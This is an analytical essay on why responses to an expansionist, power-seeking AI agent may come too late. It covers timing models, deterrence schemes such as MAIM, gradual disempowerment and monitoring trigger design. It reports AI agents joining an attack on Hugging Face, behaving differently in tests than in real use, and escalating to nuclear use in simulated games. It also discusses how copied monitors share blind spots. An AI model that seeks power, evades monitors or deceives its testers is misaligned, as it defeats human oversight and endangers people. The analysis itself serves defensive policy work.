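Trump objected more broadly, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival that does not, the same problem Anthropic faces on a smaller scale. That risk favours an agreement with the rival over a unilateral pause, provided that each side can check what the other is doing.

Defenders also need capable AI. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not have studied so much material in the time they had without AI help. But both used existing systems, so their experience supports giving defenders access to current models more than it supports training stronger ones quickly.

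## Whether the same delays would meet an expansionist AI agent

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI agent that seeks power without limit, so any forecast of the response has to be based on whether the causes of delay among states would still apply. Some of them, such as doubt about a rising power's aims, can arise with any opponent whose intentions are hard to judge. Others depend on elections or arms factories and may matter less when the threatened parties are themselves AI agents. The faster the expansionist agent grows, the less time others have to stop it.

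### How early a response must start

Suppose an agent controls a share P0 of some resource, such as the world's computing power, and the share doubles every D months. Once it reaches Pmax, nobody can stop the agent. That takes log2(Pmax/P0) doublings, so a response that needs L months to take effect must start no later than month

D × log2(Pmax/P0) − L.

The table follows an agent that grows from 1 to 32 per cent, which takes five doublings. These are stipulated numbers, not estimates.

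| Doubling time | Share reaches 32% | Latest start for a 12-month response | Latest start for a 6-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 60 | Month 48, at a share of 16% | Month 54, at a share of 23% |
| 4 months | Month 20 | Month 8, at a share of 4% | Month 14, at a share of 11% |
| 2 months | Month 10 | Already too late at month 0 | Month 4, at a share of 4% |

If the agent's share doubles every four months, a 12-month response must start while the agent holds only 4 per cent. Someone who makes the mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria found, and expects the agent to keep gaining 2 points every four months, will think at that point that 56 months remain, when only 12 do. An AI agent in the same position might calculate the time left correctly and still not act on it, as several models did in the games Huynh and colleagues ran.

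In practice, nobody would have such exact figures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Under steady doubling, though, a twofold error about the danger point moves the latest time to start a response by only one doubling time. If the agent in the second row became unstoppable at 16 per cent, a 12-month response would have to start in month 4 instead of month 8, and cutting the response to six months would more than make up for the four months lost. Growth may also level off as the agent runs short of chips, electricity or money, which would leave more time.

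### Leaving the work to others

While an expansionist agent runs on one company's machines, that company can stop it alone, and everyone knows which company it is. This is the favourable version of the volunteer's dilemma, in which the others can safely do nothing. If the agent has copied itself to ten companies' machines, all ten must act. No company can then rely on another to stop the agent, but none has much reason to give up the agent's services unless it expects the other nine to do the same. The problem becomes more like that of Brill and Corda, neither of which could hold Aster off alone.

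Bounded AI agents have so far shown little deliberate buck-passing. Their weakness is that many may be copies of one model. Suppose ten agents each have a 20 per cent chance of reporting an expansionist. The chance that at least one reports it is 89 per cent if they decide independently, but only 20 per cent if they all decide alike. Real copies fall between these two cases because they have different instructions and see different things. For example, a few agents refused to join the July attack on Hugging Face, though most copies of the same model took part.

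In principle, copies have less reason to wait for one another than states do. A player in Diekmann's game holds back because somebody else may act. An agent that expects its copies to decide exactly as it does can rule this out, since either they all act and each gets b − c, or they all hold back and each gets nothing. But the results of Huynh and colleagues suggest that a model's habits matter more than this reasoning. If the expansionist runs on the same model as the agents watching it, they may also share a blind spot with it.

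*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes simulated societies of language models that lived off a shared resource, in which one agent could be given privileges over turn order and how much to take. Across eleven models, adding a dominant agent cut the survival rate by 64.9 per cent on average. The other agents had no way to communicate, punish the dominant agent or form a coalition, so the experiment measured the harm such an agent can do but could not test whether the others would have resisted it.

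### Hoping that the agent wants little

Most AI agents that use more computing power next year will be doing what their owners want. People will therefore often be right to tolerate this growth, as Brill was right to concede when Aster probably wanted only the province. They can also read an AI agent's records or run copies of it in tests, which no government could do with Hitler. But an agent may behave differently in real use than in a test, and a model's stated intentions can mislead, as they did in Payne's simulated crises.

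An agent with limited aims would also struggle to prove that its aims will stay limited, because someone could later change its instructions or retrain it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem for the United States, which might want to assure rivals that its advanced AI will not threaten their existence. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave, but current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour that developers intend.

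Bounded agents have little use for more power, so they also have little to gain from keeping it away from others. This may make them especially easy to appease or recruit. An agent that only wants to finish a delivery schedule loses little if another system seizes half the world's data centres, provided the deliveries arrive. An expansionist could win its help by offering to complete the schedule, much as Qin won over neighbours by promising them land, and could easily keep the promise. No experiment has yet directly tested whether bounded agents behave this way.

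### Short horizons and narrow duties

Edelstein argues that leaders cooperate with a rising power because the danger will fall on their successors. Fast growth weakens this motive. With a doubling time of four months, the agent in the table becomes unstoppable in 20 months, which is within the term of most governments. A company may still plan only as far ahead as its next product launch.

An AI agent's time horizon can be even shorter than that of a minister about to leave office, who at least has a party and a reputation to think of. Suppose an agent's task is to book freight until the end of the month. It gives no weight to a danger that arrives in month 20, so it has no reason to send even a warning that takes almost no effort. Developers could give agents longer-lasting goals, but such agents would have more reason to protect themselves and gather resources. A standing duty to report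 certain signs is safer, because an agent can follow it without caring about the distant future.

Such a duty must be explicit because agents tend to keep to their assigned work. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams often did so even when they saw harm. Training agents to stay in scope should make expansionist agents rarer, but it may also leave fewer agents willing to resist them.

### Deciding quickly without authority

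A single AI agent has no parliament or coalition partners and can decide in seconds. But it may lack the authority to cut off another system's access or spend money, and then it has to ask people and wait. Suppose four months of the 12-month response go to noticing the danger, five to deciding and three to acting. If monitoring agents notice the danger at once, the response takes eight months. With a doubling time of two months, the 12-month response would be too late even if it started immediately, but the eight-month one can start as late as month 2. If agents could also make the decision at once, the response would take three months and could start as late as month 7. But the agents would need the power to shut down other systems, and an expansionist that gained control of the agents would have that power too.

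The deepest division among people may be between governments that fear one another. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China risks defeat by the rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI. A government that worries mostly about defeat will build stronger AI, which is internal balancing against the other state. If this makes either country more likely to create an agent it cannot control, balancing against the rival increases the danger from AI. Britain did not face this problem in the 1930s, because the fighters it built against Germany did not threaten Britain. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they urge the United States not to provoke China.

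### Growing too slowly or too fast to resist

One reason for optimism is that an agent which expands openly makes enemies. If others resist, the agent loses more than it gains by expanding, so an agent that foresees resistance should hold back. The European record only partly supports the claim that open expansion makes enemies, since great powers tended to unite late against land powers and seldom united against sea powers that grew through trade. An agent that learned from this record might sell useful services and avoid alarming anyone.

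The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about the opposite case, in which an agent grows too fast for any coalition to respond. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He described a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. A response that takes months would come too late, so whatever stopped such an agent would have to be in place beforehand.

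Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against such a sudden rise. AI systems can help design better AI systems and can copy themselves, so each advance may speed up the next. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or block missiles, even if those attempts used superintelligence. Factories and supply chains would limit an agent that needs weapons or new chips more than one that can do damage by hacking existing computers.

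The rise might also have no single agent behind it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and states depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would, like some oil-rich states now, have less reason to listen to voters.

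All the causes of delay would be stronger in such a case. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy might boom while people lost influence over it, so there might be no clear first sign from which to measure how late the response was. There would be no aggressor to form a coalition against, and every firm that replaced its staff would have an ordinary business reason. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs, for example, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

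Kulveit and colleagues propose making the change visible by tracking measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. This assumption leaves out the possibility that resistance would interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance would be difficult, but they have not shown that people who saw their influence shrinking year after year would fail to use what remained.

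### Threats made in advance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The attacks could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

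The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line falls about as late as possible and that a country could creep towards it without ever clearly crossing it. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm probably damaged about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restart a failed training run from an earlier saved version. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that American analysts might take a Chinese order of chips for a cloud service as a bid for superintelligence, or overlook a new design that needs few chips. In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials.

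Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They say most projections have automated research taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also think a vague red line can work, noting that no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what attack would provoke a war. The grid is a weak example, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. Months may also be too short if governments need a year to respond.

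MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that affects how stable it would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × H)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, I is the cost of trying and H is the harm from a nuclear war. If I is 5 and H is 100, the prize must exceed about 17 when π is 90 per cent, but 950 when π is 10 per cent. States with well-protected arsenals can therefore afford to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate, so waiting is no longer safe. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because rivals would disrupt the project before it succeeded. This requires them to act in time, which is what threatened states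 have often failed to do.

Governments would also have to prepare their threats early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may not develop methods of sabotage quickly enough. It adds that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. If projects became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

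All of these threats are aimed at governments. They might persuade a government not to build a dangerous agent, but an agent that had already escaped its developer would have no reason to care about the developer's losses. To deter the agent itself, people would have to make it expect to lose what it had gained. An agent familiar with how slowly people had reacted to earlier warnings might doubt this.

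### Triggers, duties and automatic responses

If governments or companies agree in advance what will trigger a response, they need not argue about it when the danger appears. The trigger may have to be set low, because the timing condition requires it to come before the agent's share reaches Pmax/2^(L/D), which is 4 per cent in the example with a four-month doubling time. MIRI prefers early signs that outsiders can check, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and accepts that acting on them would delay some of the benefits of AI.

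An early trigger will often be wrong. Suppose one growing system in a hundred is an expansionist, and a test detects 90 per cent of expansionists but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Then only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. That error rate is tolerable if the first step is to suspend a system's access for a day while somebody investigates, but not if it is to bomb a data centre. Frequent false alarms are also a reason to keep the first step minor, so that the people who take it do not become reluctant to respond to the next alarm.

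Someone must also have the job of acting, like the safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. The researchers also tried giving the agents a shared chat, but it helped only partly and only with two of the more capable models. A company can appoint such a safety lead or a human officer with the same powers. States have no manager to appoint one for them, though a treaty could name the country or agency that moves first. The others might then contribute too little, as Little Atlantis did, so the arrangement works best if the leader can act effectively without them.

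Other proposals are meant to make delay less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the timing condition, resilience raises Pmax, because a more resilient society can stop a larger agent. But each doubling of Pmax adds only one doubling time to the period in which a response can still work. If the agent doubles every two months, raising the limit from 32 to 64 per cent adds two months.

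Automatic commitments would save more time. If five countries promise to cut an agent off as soon as any one of them raises the alarm, none can wait for the others. But such commitments also recreate the danger of chain-ganging, because one country's mistake commits all five. Suppose each country has its own monitoring system, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real expansionist and a 2 per cent chance each year of raising a false alarm. The table compares five separate systems with five copies of one system that always give the same result.

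| Rule for acting | Separate systems: real threat recognised | Separate systems: false alarm in a year | Identical copies: real threat recognised | Identical copies: false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 9.6% | 80% | 2% |
| At least three of five | 94% | Under 0.01% | 80% | 2% |

Requiring three of five monitoring systems to raise an alarm in the same year nearly eliminates false alarms if the systems are independent. It doesn't help if they are identical copies, because all five would raise the same false alarms. Countries that all bought their monitoring from the same developer could therefore treat one shared error as five independent confirmations of a threat.

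Automatic responses can also worsen a crisis between rivals who believe each other's threats. When two copies of Claude played each other in Payne's simulations, both had a record of carrying out their threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. This is only one pairing in an artificial game, but it is a reason not to assume that firmer commitments always bring restraint. Allies who can count on automatic help may also take greater risks with their own AI projects, as a state may when its ally promises unconditional support.

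Under a safer commitment, each country would automatically pause its own systems, but humans would decide separately whether to attack another country's systems. A false alarm would then lead to some lost work, which is far easier to put right than a war. But an agent already running in a country outside the agreement would keep growing while the countries in it decided what to do.
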